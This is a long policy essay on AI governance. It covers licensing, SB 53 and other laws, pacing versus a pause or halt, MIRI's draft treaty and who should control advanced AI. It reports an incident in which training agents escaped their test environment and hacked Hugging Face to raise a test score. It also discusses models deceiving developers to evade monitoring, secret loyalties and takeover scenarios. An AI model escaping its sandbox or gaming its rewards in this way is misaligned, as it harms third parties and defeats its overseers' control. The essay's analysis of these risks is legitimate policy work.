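Other people worry about how governments would use the power to license AI. The summit's leaders most wanted to prevent people from seizing power with AI, and licensing could make such a seizure easier, because a president who controlled the licences could withhold them from companies that displeased him. Requiring a licence to run or modify a model would also be hard to reconcile with open-source AI, which Belrose favoured.

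OpenAI's Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki also argue that a future with widely distributed power is safer. They compare safeguards for AI to better roads, seat belts and traffic laws, which made driving safer without stopping people from driving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). This view is convenient for a company that sells AI to hundreds of millions of people. The comparison also supports regulation more than they may intend, since carmakers have to meet mandatory safety standards and drivers need licences.

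Someone who fears the state can still accept some of the four kinds of rule, though licensing should worry them most. Disclosure laws give officials information but little power over what companies build. Liability leaves decisions to courts, which are harder for a president to control than agencies are.

### If a model leaves its test environment

Suppose a developer finds that a model in training has escaped from its test environment and entered another company's computers without injuring anyone. The attack on Hugging Face was similar. It lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of OpenAI's agents, which were trying to get a better score on a test of hacking skills.

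Under a policy like Anthropic's, the developer would discuss the escape in its next risk report, within three to six months. If it decided that the model posed significantly greater risks than those it had already analysed, it would have to publish an analysis within 30 days. It could keep training in the meantime. If the developer had signed the White House accord, it would have broken its promise, and its own staff would have to fix the problem and tell the board committee.

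SB 53 might not require a developer to report such an escape. Loss of control and theft of a model's weights count as critical safety incidents only if they cause death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but an ordinary break-in probably doesn't qualify. The category most likely to apply covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. No one has to be hurt, but the behaviour must show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and tests designed to bring out such deception don't count. A lawyer could also argue that a model which slips through a hole in a sandbox hasn't deceived anyone. If the developer decides that the escape qualifies, it has 15 days to tell the state.

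The FRONTIER Act would settle most of this, since it counts loss of control as an incident even without harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. People could still argue about what "control" means. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected to the talk of "rogue" models after the Hugging Face attack. In Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, she attributes the attack to faulty rewards on a task that the AI had been directed to do and given the access to carry out. She was criticising how people describe AI, but a developer could use her point to claim that it never lost control of its model.

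An Illinois auditor would review the incident at the next annual audit and could establish whether the developer had followed its own procedures. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) requires a company's framework to address risks from the internal use of models, so a good auditor might also have found the hole in the sandbox before the model did.

The Future of Life Institute's strict liability law would apply only if the break-in caused $1 billion of damage or seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. A licensing regulator could order the developer to stop if the licence covered training. The Leadership Now Project's proposal to let the government halt deployment wouldn't cover a model the developer had never released.

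California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The title page of his complaint cites the state's much older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. His office argues in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes his claim that the hack was one of 80 known incidents. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, which could cost it far more than SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation.

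OpenAI replied that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson complains that the suit singles the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. Even if he is right, that is a better reason to pass a law covering every lab than to leave OpenAI alone.

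## Pacing, pauses and a worldwide halt

A law that covered every American lab could still let them all train a more capable model every few months. People in the movement who want to slow or stop this propose three different policies. *Pacing* means slowing frontier development through coordination, without stopping it. A *pause* stops the training of more capable models for a set time or until stated conditions are met. MIRI's *halt* would apply worldwide and have no fixed end date.

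| | Trigger | Scope | Enforcement | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing | Safety work falls behind | The speed of frontier development | Companies and outside evaluators, later governments | None, though the speed can change |
| Pause | A decision to stop now, or a failed safety test | Training of more capable models | Agreement between companies, or governments | A date, or stated conditions |
| Halt | A treaty, before anyone builds a dangerous system | Training, chips and research in every country | Governments, through inspections, sanctions and in the last resort force | When superintelligence is safe to build, perhaps after decades |

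People often conflate pacing, pauses and a worldwide halt. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports momentum for "an AI pause or pacing mechanism", although a company can pace itself without stopping training. The line between a pause and a halt is unclear, however, because a pause whose conditions take thirty years to meet would be a halt in practice.

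### What people have signed

In March 2023 Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing giant AI systems. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, but it didn't lead to a pause. Six months later Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected it to stop the companies, whose executives were locked in a "race to the bottom". The letter didn't bind its signatories, and Musk now leads xAI, which trains frontier models.

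The Future of Life Institute asked for much more in its Statement on Superintelligence in the autumn of 2025. The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". The Institute appears to count about 134,000 signatures, which it checks by email and filters for spam and duplicates. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, a poll released at the same time found that about two in three American adults thought nobody should create superintelligence, at least until it is proven safe and controllable.

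The policy analyst Dean Ball objected that the statement gave no detail about how a moratorium would work. The blogger Scott Alexander answered that a statement of consensus motivates people to develop the details. That is a fair defence of signing it, but if the details come later, the signatures can't show how many people support any particular policy, because one signatory may have in mind an American law and another a treaty with inspectors. The statement also doesn't say who decides whether scientists agree.

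More than a thousand employees of the frontier developers asked for less in *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July 2026. It asks the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Fortune (2026) calls the wording careful and slightly vague. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the employees call for neither a stop nor a pause. They want the tools developed but don't ask anyone to use them yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, strongly endorsed the request and would have gone somewhat further.

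A launch-day copy of the list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. The software developer Simon Willison later counted 1,324, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and is now at Safe Superintelligence. An engineer could sign and keep training the next model without contradicting herself, because the premise is that no company can slow down alone. This is another prisoner's dilemma, but companies can't verify that the others will cooperate the way programs might by reading each other's source code.

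In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, say the employees' request assumes that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously dangerous, and that an option to slow down is a good response. They are uncertain about the risk but support preparing now, with policies that would do little harm if the fears proved overblown. That seems sensible even for someone who doubts that full automation is close, since verification tools will take time to develop.

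### Amodei's plan and its critics

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive moved from preparing a slowdown to proposing one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons: AI had begun to help build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

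He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do even if its rivals did not. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

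Altman agreed about pacing and promised to admit evaluators. Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* cautions that neither man endorsed the whole plan. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would not address Amodei's first worry, because a company can use a model to build a better one without releasing either.

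Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, outlines legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that the legislation would let the government block unsafe models and might make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

How much such a wait matters depends on how fast the rest of the work goes. Suppose a developer takes six months to get from one model to the next. A wait of two or three months stretches this to eight or nine, slowing progress to between two-thirds and three-quarters of its old speed. If AI then cuts the six months of work to three, the whole cycle takes five or six months, which is as fast as before or slightly faster. The wait would still rule out the most extreme scenarios, because no developer could produce more than about six generations a year, however good its AI became at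 research.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), who often critiques technology executives' manifestos, asks why the AI industry should set its own pace. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race, preparing to sell shares and boasting of a $30 trillion market. A slowdown that preserves the current ranking benefits the leader. Amodei invites suspicion of self-interest by promising time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI". But he also asks for outside verification and says that Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. His plan could be good even if it is self-interested, but Karpf's objection is a reason to have governments set the limits.

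In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks very small. He also attacks Anthropic's "race to the top", the idea that a successful, responsible company pulls its rivals towards better practices. He thinks Anthropic also induces its rivals to race to superintelligence, and that its own best practices are still "woefully inadequate".

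In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) admits that leading the field accelerates it. He still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, answered that Congress must ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently, which as written is stricter than MIRI's proposed halt.

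PauseAI, a campaign with separate organisations in several countries, had been asking for a stop since 2023. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, said on Liron Shapira's podcast *Doom Debates* that she was amazed how vindicated her group had been in so short a time. Shapira, who volunteers for PauseAI, had just listed the employees' letter among the signs that prominent people were starting to agree with it. But Elmore's demand goes well beyond the letter. "You don't make the problem worse before you figure out your plan," she said, and she wants a pause before any other step. It would last through a period of democratic deliberation and leave open what happens afterwards. On this view, Amodei has the order reversed, since he would have companies go on making more capable models while they worked out the plan. ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, asks politicians to prohibit superintelligence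 itself, a position closer to MIRI's.

### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI had published its alternative in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with a commentary on each article. Scher and colleagues describe its numbers as guesses that need further study. Parties would promise not to develop superintelligence, defined as an AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Anyone who broke the training limits without authorisation would count as trying to build one, so prosecutors would not have to prove intent.

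An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would run the treaty by consensus. A technical body under the Council would set the detailed rules. In an emergency, that body's director could tighten the limits immediately. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it, and either country could veto it sooner.

*Limits on training.* The treaty sets its limits on training in computing operations. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

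| Training run | Rule | Time needed by 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed | Up to 7.3 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing | 7.3 days to 2 years |
| More than 10²³, on a model from before the treaty | Prohibited | 73 days |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited | 2 years |

The ceiling of 10²⁴ is a hundredth of the threshold at which California's SB 53 applies. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling. People could keep using those models, and the technical body could make exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars.

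*Registration of chips.* Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared facility and register it. The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips but would need approval to move them.

The last column of the table shows what somebody could do with the largest cluster that needs no registration, which is 16 H100 chips. An H100 performs up to 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format that the treaty uses as its unit. It runs twice as fast in a less precise 8-bit format, but Scher and colleagues assume that training uses only half of a chip's capacity, so the two adjustments cancel out. Sixteen chips therefore perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, and would take 63 million seconds, or two years, to perform 10²⁴ operations. Training in the 16-bit format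 would take four years.

Two years is long enough to make cheating on a new model impractical. The lower limit for older models looks much weaker. Some of them have open weights, so a small team could download one, reach the treaty's limit on further training in eleven weeks, and secretly keep training it.

*Monitoring.* Inspectors would watch the declared facilities with cameras and power measurements, and could rerun a sample of the work to check that owners had described it honestly. Training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so slow cables would help to prevent training. If inspectors couldn't tell what a facility was doing, the owner would have to switch it off. The technical body would also track new chips from the factory onwards, and members would normally refuse to sell any to countries outside the treaty.

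*Restrictions on research.* Member countries would have to stop research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips and on ways of spreading training across hidden sites. They couldn't fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. Officials would check compliance by interviewing researchers, monitoring where they work and placing auditors in some organisations.

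*Enforcement.* Members could demand an inspection of a suspicious site and would offer asylum to whistleblowers. If a country persisted, they would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then "disrupt, slow, or impede" its work by other means.

Scher and colleagues leave the conditions for lifting the restrictions open to debate. They suggest that alignment researchers should first have a years-long record of solving problems and agree on which methods work. They also suggest strong controls on misuse and a joint international AI project under global monitoring. Because the Council acts by consensus, either the United States or China alone could presumably keep the restrictions in place. A country that disagreed could withdraw, which would defeat the agreement's purpose.

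### Yudkowsky and the rogue data centre

Yudkowsky had described enforcement much more bluntly in "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down", published in *Time* on 29 March 2023. He wanted a worldwide ceiling on the computing power used to train AI, which would fall as algorithms improved, with no exemption for governments or armies. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, he wrote, other states should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium and be willing to destroy the data centre by airstrike.

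People have argued about that sentence ever since, most fiercely after the attack on Altman's home in April 2026. In Shapira's *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, an AI engineer named John Alioto called it violent rhetoric that had helped create the moment. Shapira replied that force would be used only after someone had egregiously violated a policy that governments had adopted, as with any strictly enforced treaty. When Shapira described this as a strike on a state that had broken a democratically adopted treaty, Alioto told him he was misstating Yudkowsky's position.

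Shapira is right that Yudkowsky was addressing governments. Yudkowsky didn't call on private individuals to attack anyone in the passage, and Alioto said he didn't blame campaigners for other people's crimes. But Alioto is right that Shapira's version is milder than the original. A country that never signed the agreement hasn't broken it, and the United Nations Charter forbids attacking that country except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. To justify the strike as self-defence, a government would have to regard building superintelligence as an attack on everyone. That view follows if Yudkowsky's argument about extinction is sound, but hardly anyone who rejects his argument will accept it.

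Scher and colleagues use more diplomatic wording but keep most of the substance. They write that a non-signatory creating a single superintelligence would be "comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange", and that countries must treat it accordingly. Their inspections would give a suspected country more chances to clear itself before anyone considered bombing.

### Could inspectors verify a halt?

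A halt will work only if inspectors can verify it, rivals join, better algorithms don't defeat the limits, and people use the time well.

The strongest evidence that a halt could be verified is the chip supply chain. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. China is developing its own supply chain, but copying all of this secretly would be hard. Nuclear inspectors already monitor more than 700 declared facilities around the world.

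Finding the chips that already exist is harder. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably locate a data centre with the power of 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. On the same speed assumptions as before, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would pass the training ceiling in 12 days but need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law. The low ceiling therefore gives inspectors time to catch a cheat who has broken the rules but is still far behind the frontier.

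The draft treaty is weaker on inference, or running models, than on training them. Scher and colleagues concentrated on training because in August 2025 it wasn't obvious that running existing models could do much to advance superintelligence. They warned that if developers trained an AI that could substantially automate AI research, governments would also have to control what people run, which would take more invasive measures. A year later Amodei wrote that AI was starting to build the next generation of AI. If he is right, the treaty already needs rewriting. Scher and colleagues did say that the treaty would probably suffice if governments adopted it soon, and that delay could undermine it.

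### Would rivals join?

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between the two countries without global enforcement might provide a couple of years before a third country caught up. They concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. They expect leaders to act once they understand the danger. That may be true, but it assumes leaders will come to share MIRI's view of the danger.

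Amodei's much milder plan met resistance in both the US and China. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, saw the plan as an attempt to hold China back and preserve American dominance. The newspaper had some grounds for this. According to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei would combine pacing with restrictions on sending advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

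MIRI's proposed treaty offers China an equal vote and supervised access to chips, so Beijing's dislike of Amodei's plan doesn't show that it would refuse MIRI's. But the same terms make the treaty harder to win support for in Washington, because the United States would give up its lead, as Scher and colleagues admit. Shapira recalls congressional staff telling him and another PauseAI volunteer, in the late summer of 2026, that they weren't going to do a treaty. A couple of weeks later, after Jacob Coxon's public warning, staff asked how much money Congress should give the American AI Safety Institute. That is a big change of mood, but funding an institute is a much smaller step than letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

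In his argument about authoritarian states, Amodei assumes that the winner of the race will control what it builds. MIRI disagrees, and holds that a superintelligence built by a careful American company would be as deadly as one built by a Chinese laboratory. People who agree with Amodei about alignment therefore have a reason to race, or at least to stay ahead, that people who agree with MIRI lack. Diplomacy can't settle which view of alignment is correct.

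### Would better algorithms defeat the limits?

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, if sixteen chips take two years to train a model today, they could train an equally capable one in eight months if they started a year from now, and in 27 days if they started three years from now. Inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually for home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the required computation about sevenfold by itself.

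This is why the treaty restricts research, which its drafters say is normally a bad idea. They think the restrictions are feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical. Most researchers would obey the law, and a ban on funding and publication would slow down many of the rest. But interviews and employment records can't reveal research that AI models do themselves, and a small group with a new approach might need only ordinary computers.

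American courts might also object. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine from printing an explanation of how the hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether such a ban violates free speech. A rule against teaching certain kinds of mathematics would surely raise that question again.

Some people in the movement fear that a state that tracks researchers and chips would abuse that power. Scher and colleagues accept that it could, but argue that the present course is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of an obedient superintelligence. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks superintelligence is near, but someone who thinks it is fifty years away would be accepting surveillance now to prevent a danger that might never arrive.

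### What would people do with the time?

Amodei thinks the 2023 letter came too early. He asks, "what would you do with the extra time?" and compares studying the models of that period to learning human psychology from bacteria. Those models couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Today's models can, so he believes an extra year or two of alignment work would greatly reduce the risk.

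His comparison is a problem for a halt as well as an early pause. If weak models teach researchers little about stronger ones, a halt at today's level would leave them studying today's models for decades. They could still do a lot, because existing models are poorly understood and the treaty allows exceptions for safety evaluations. Amodei's own description of current models as an almost endless source of insight also suggests that researchers could keep busy for years without new ones.

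A halt would also give governments time to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power, which Scher and colleagues expect to take years even if alignment turns out to be easy. They think a pause of around five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They would rather prepare for a long halt that leaders can shorten.

Other safety researchers would pause only in response to signs of danger. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that companies test their models for dangerous abilities and pause together whenever a model fails. This avoids pausing over harmless systems and gives companies a reason to improve their tests. MIRI replies that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear, so developers might discover the danger only after training the model. The July attack on Hugging Face supports MIRI's argument,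 because it happened during a test of hacking skills. But the agents did limited damage, and a conditional pause could have started the next day.

Some people also hope that a short slowdown would be enough because AI could do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues think this might work with much more caution than companies now show, but they call relying on it an irresponsible gamble. Christiano and Shlegeris are more hopeful about the years before superintelligence. This optimism largely explains why someone can fear superintelligence and still prefer pacing.

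A supporter of a halt can still want Amodei's first step. Scher and colleagues propose building up to their treaty in stages, starting with transparency and measures that build trust between governments. Evaluators inside the companies would help with that, as would the hotline for AI incidents that the United States and China have agreed on. But once governments could verify a slowdown, Amodei would use that ability to keep development at a safe speed, while MIRI would use it to stop development altogether.

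## Who should own and control advanced AI

People who agree about when to build more capable AI can still disagree about who should have it. Someone who mainly fears that AI will escape human control may want all the work done in one guarded laboratory, while someone who mainly fears a dictator may want it spread across as many places as possible.

Ownership, operational control and the right to the benefits of an advanced AI usually go together, but different parties can hold them. *Ownership* is legal title to the model or to the company that made it. *Operational control* is the power to decide what the model is trained to do, who may use it and when to switch it off. The *right to the benefits* is a claim on the profits, or on use of the model. For example, a government could control an AI that a company owns, and both could owe a share of the profits to the public.

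| Position | Who owns it | Who controls it | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with special governance | Shareholders | Managers, under directors chosen partly or wholly by a trust or foundation | Shareholders and customers |
| A national project | A government or its contractors | The government | Whoever the government decides |
| An international project | A treaty organisation | Member governments, by vote | Members, and other countries that keep the rules |
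| Wide distribution | Many companies, or the public | Whoever runs a copy | Anyone who can run or rent one |
| Nobody, until it is safe | Nobody | Nobody, while governments enforce a ban | Nobody yet |

### Companies with special governance

Anthropic and OpenAI both defend private ownership, with an unusual governing body overseeing the business. They argue that companies already have the staff and money to build advanced AI well, and that competition stops any one company from dominating and gives them all a reason to sell their AI widely. They also argue that a body with no stake in the profits can overrule the shareholders when safety requires it.

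Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company and can choose a growing number of its directors, eventually a majority. But a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. It later added a business that capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest ones, with anything above the cap going to the non-profit. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the non-profit's control of the business. Former employees, legal scholars and scientists, including Hinton, campaigned against it. Their open letter of April 2025, "Not For Private Gain", asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. OpenAI announced in May that the non-profit would stay in control, and in October, after negotiating with both states, it completed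 a different restructuring that removed the cap on profits. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and received about 26 per cent of its shares.

The campaigners succeeded on who controls OpenAI but mostly failed on who receives its profits. Under the old rules, an early investor who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion, and the non-profit would have received everything beyond that. The non-profit may do better with its new shares if AI makes OpenAI merely very rich. But if AI produces the enormous wealth the cap was meant for, the non-profit's share falls from nearly all of it to about a quarter, or less if OpenAI issues more shares.

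The premise that a board can overrule shareholders has had one serious test. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman, nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Directors with full legal control can still lose to employees the company needs. Employees could use the same power to restrain a reckless chief executive, but only until AI can do their jobs.

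### A national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) that the US government would run some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and that it should. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligence will decide which countries are militarily dominant.
2. A start-up cannot protect its weights from Chinese intelligence.
3. A country with a comfortable lead can afford to slow down for safety when it matters most.
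4. An elected government with courts and a chain of command is a safer holder of such power than a chief executive.

He doesn't insist on state ownership. Companies could work for the government as defence contractors do, so that the state would have control while shareholders kept ownership and some of the profit.

Others expect governments to step in but don't welcome it. The older essay *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* argues that powerful militaries would have to be very naive to let AI research continue in private indefinitely. It treats this as a reason to work on cooperation between countries, since an arms race could lead governments to make reckless decisions while building AI.

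In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander questions whether it matters much who wins a race to build advanced AI, though he would still prefer "the good guys" to win if there has to be one. He suggests that Xi Jinping put Uighurs in camps because he feared a revolt, and that a ruler with an aligned superintelligence would have no reason to build camps because nobody could revolt. This seems too optimistic, since a ruler who can't be overthrown has also lost a strong reason to treat people well, and some rulers persecute people out of conviction.

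The problem with the third premise is that rivals may not let a leader keep its lead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that a state will sabotage a rival it sees about to gain permanent dominance. The state could start with cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, bomb data centres. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and want states to make it a stable form of deterrence. They oppose a secretive American crash programme because China would probably notice it and respond.

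Their deterrent requires no treaty, unlike MIRI's halt, but it works only if rivals notice a bid for dominance in time. Unlike a missile launch, a better algorithm running in an existing data centre might give rivals very little to see, and the deterrent would then fail in the case that matters most.

### One project or several

The most careful comparison is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) by Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford that studies how society might handle a transition to superintelligence. The paper examines what would happen if the several Western projects became one.

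A single project would have no Western competitor to beat to market, so Forethought expects it to reduce racing between companies, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can race each other, and regulation could slow several projects down without merging them. Competition also has safety benefits, because it gives companies a reason to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

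*Racing with China.* Pooling the West's AI chips in one project could lengthen the American lead, and the United States could then use some of that lead to go more slowly. But China might respond by merging its own projects, or try to delay the Americans by blockading Taiwan. The merged Western project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. It would also be hard to stop at the crucial moment, even with a good lead, if politicians had justified it as a way to beat China. Forethought's best guess is that merging would make this race worse.

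Merging AI projects into one would give thieves fewer targets. Suppose, for illustration, that three projects each have a 20 per cent chance of having their model weights stolen. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent. A single project with the same defences would face only a 20 per cent chance, and it would also have more money and the government's help. But it would be a much more attractive target. Forethought concludes that merging would do more to stop weaker thieves, such as criminal groups, than to stop China, which has the skill to break in and would have an even stronger motive.

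Forethought sees concentration of power as the clearest downside of a single project. Fewer people outside the project would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing. The project would be under less pressure to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also be closer to the government, since there is only one president to deal with, and the two would be less able to check each other.

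In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought explained in *AI-Enabled Coups* why that could end in a dictatorship. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI that could do their jobs would make them unnecessary. A leader could openly build AI that obeys only him. An insider could hide a secret loyalty in a model that the government then adopts. Or a small group could keep exclusive access to an AI much better than anyone else's at strategy or hacking. A single project makes exclusive access easier, because nobody else has a comparable system, and makes a secret loyalty harder to detect, because fewer outsiders are competent to look for one. AI-enabled coups are the danger that the leaders at the 2026 summit most wanted to put more resources into addressing.

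A better design could reduce the danger. Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and barring the project from lobbying or investing in the media. But unlike competition between projects, these rules would constrain the project only as long as somebody enforced them. Forethought has seen no plan that comes close to explaining what would stop a project from ignoring them once it was powerful enough. It tentatively concludes that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good. It holds more firmly that nobody should be very confident that merging would be good.

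Whether merging is worthwhile depends on how bad each disaster would be as well as how likely it is. Suppose merging would cut the chance of an AI takeover from 20 to 15 per cent but raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 5 to 12 per cent. Someone who thinks the two equally bad should oppose merging, because the total risk rises by two points. Someone who thinks a takeover twice as bad, because it would probably kill everyone, should favour merging, because the five-point fall in takeover risk counts as ten points and outweighs the seven-point rise in dictatorship risk. Nobody knows the real figures, and Forethought doubts that merging would reduce the risk of an AI takeover much.

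### A single international project

Several governments could share a project to build advanced AI, which would address the worry that a national project leaves one government in control. ControlAI's plan *A Narrow Path* (October 2024) would first keep everyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. During that time, countries would set up an international oversight system, with a joint laboratory for advanced research under strict control. The plan assumes that unrestricted competition leads to disaster, that no country will trust another to hold the technology alone, and that governments can build institutions strong enough to hold it jointly.

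Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* gives a more detailed design for a joint project, modelled on Intelsat, the organisation through which countries ran early communications satellites together. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, chosen for their intelligence ties or their place in the chip supply chain. Other countries, including China, could join later. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁷ operations outside the project unless the project approved them. Much of today's industry could continue, because this limit is ten times California's threshold and a thousand times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty.

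The proposal separates ownership, control and benefits unusually clearly. The project would own the models, but a private company would develop them under contract. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country could use a kill switch. Each founding country would hold part of the encrypted weights, so none could run the model alone. Countries outside the project would receive some of the profits and could buy access to models, as long as they didn't attack members or secretly train large models.

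Votes would follow shares in the project:

| Shareholder | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Reserved for all countries that keep the rules | 10% |
| For sale to other members, including companies | 23% |

The United States could take ordinary decisions alone. Major ones, such as when to deploy a model or what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes. The founders together have 67 per cent, so in principle the United States would need all eight partners or some outside support. But companies' shares would carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 per cent, which is enough to take major decisions alone. Forethought's summary guards against this by also requiring the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The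 draft treaty text omits this safeguard, and anyone who develops the proposal further should restore it.

America might agree because its partners would share the cost and guarantee its supply of chips. The partners could also threaten to refuse to sell it chipmaking machines, or to start a rival project. Forethought thinks such threats would be more believable if governments expected superintelligence soon and feared losing all their power to whoever built it.

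These premises are plausible if leaders are frightened enough, but Forethought is unsure about its own plan. It worries that the project could make slow and poor decisions, and could concentrate more power than well-regulated companies would. It has also become more hesitant since first proposing the plan, because it now thinks AI progress may be less explosive and ordinary commercial incentives may solve alignment. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) says Forethought doesn't currently plan to continue most of this work. MIRI has a more basic objection. It thinks a single, tightly controlled international project that built superintelligence soon would most likely kill everyone, however well its members shared the votes.

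### Wide distribution

The opposite response to the fear of concentrated power is to give AI to everyone. One way is open weights, publishing a model's trained parameters so that anyone can run or change it. Supporters such as Belrose argue that no company or government deserves a monopoly on something so powerful. They also argue that people with their own AI can resist those who would use AI against them, and that honest users and defenders greatly outnumber criminals.

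The argument depends mostly on the last premise. A thousand defenders may not help if one attacker can release a virus faster than they can make a vaccine. Nobody can recall published weights, so a developer who is wrong about a model's dangers can't correct the mistake.

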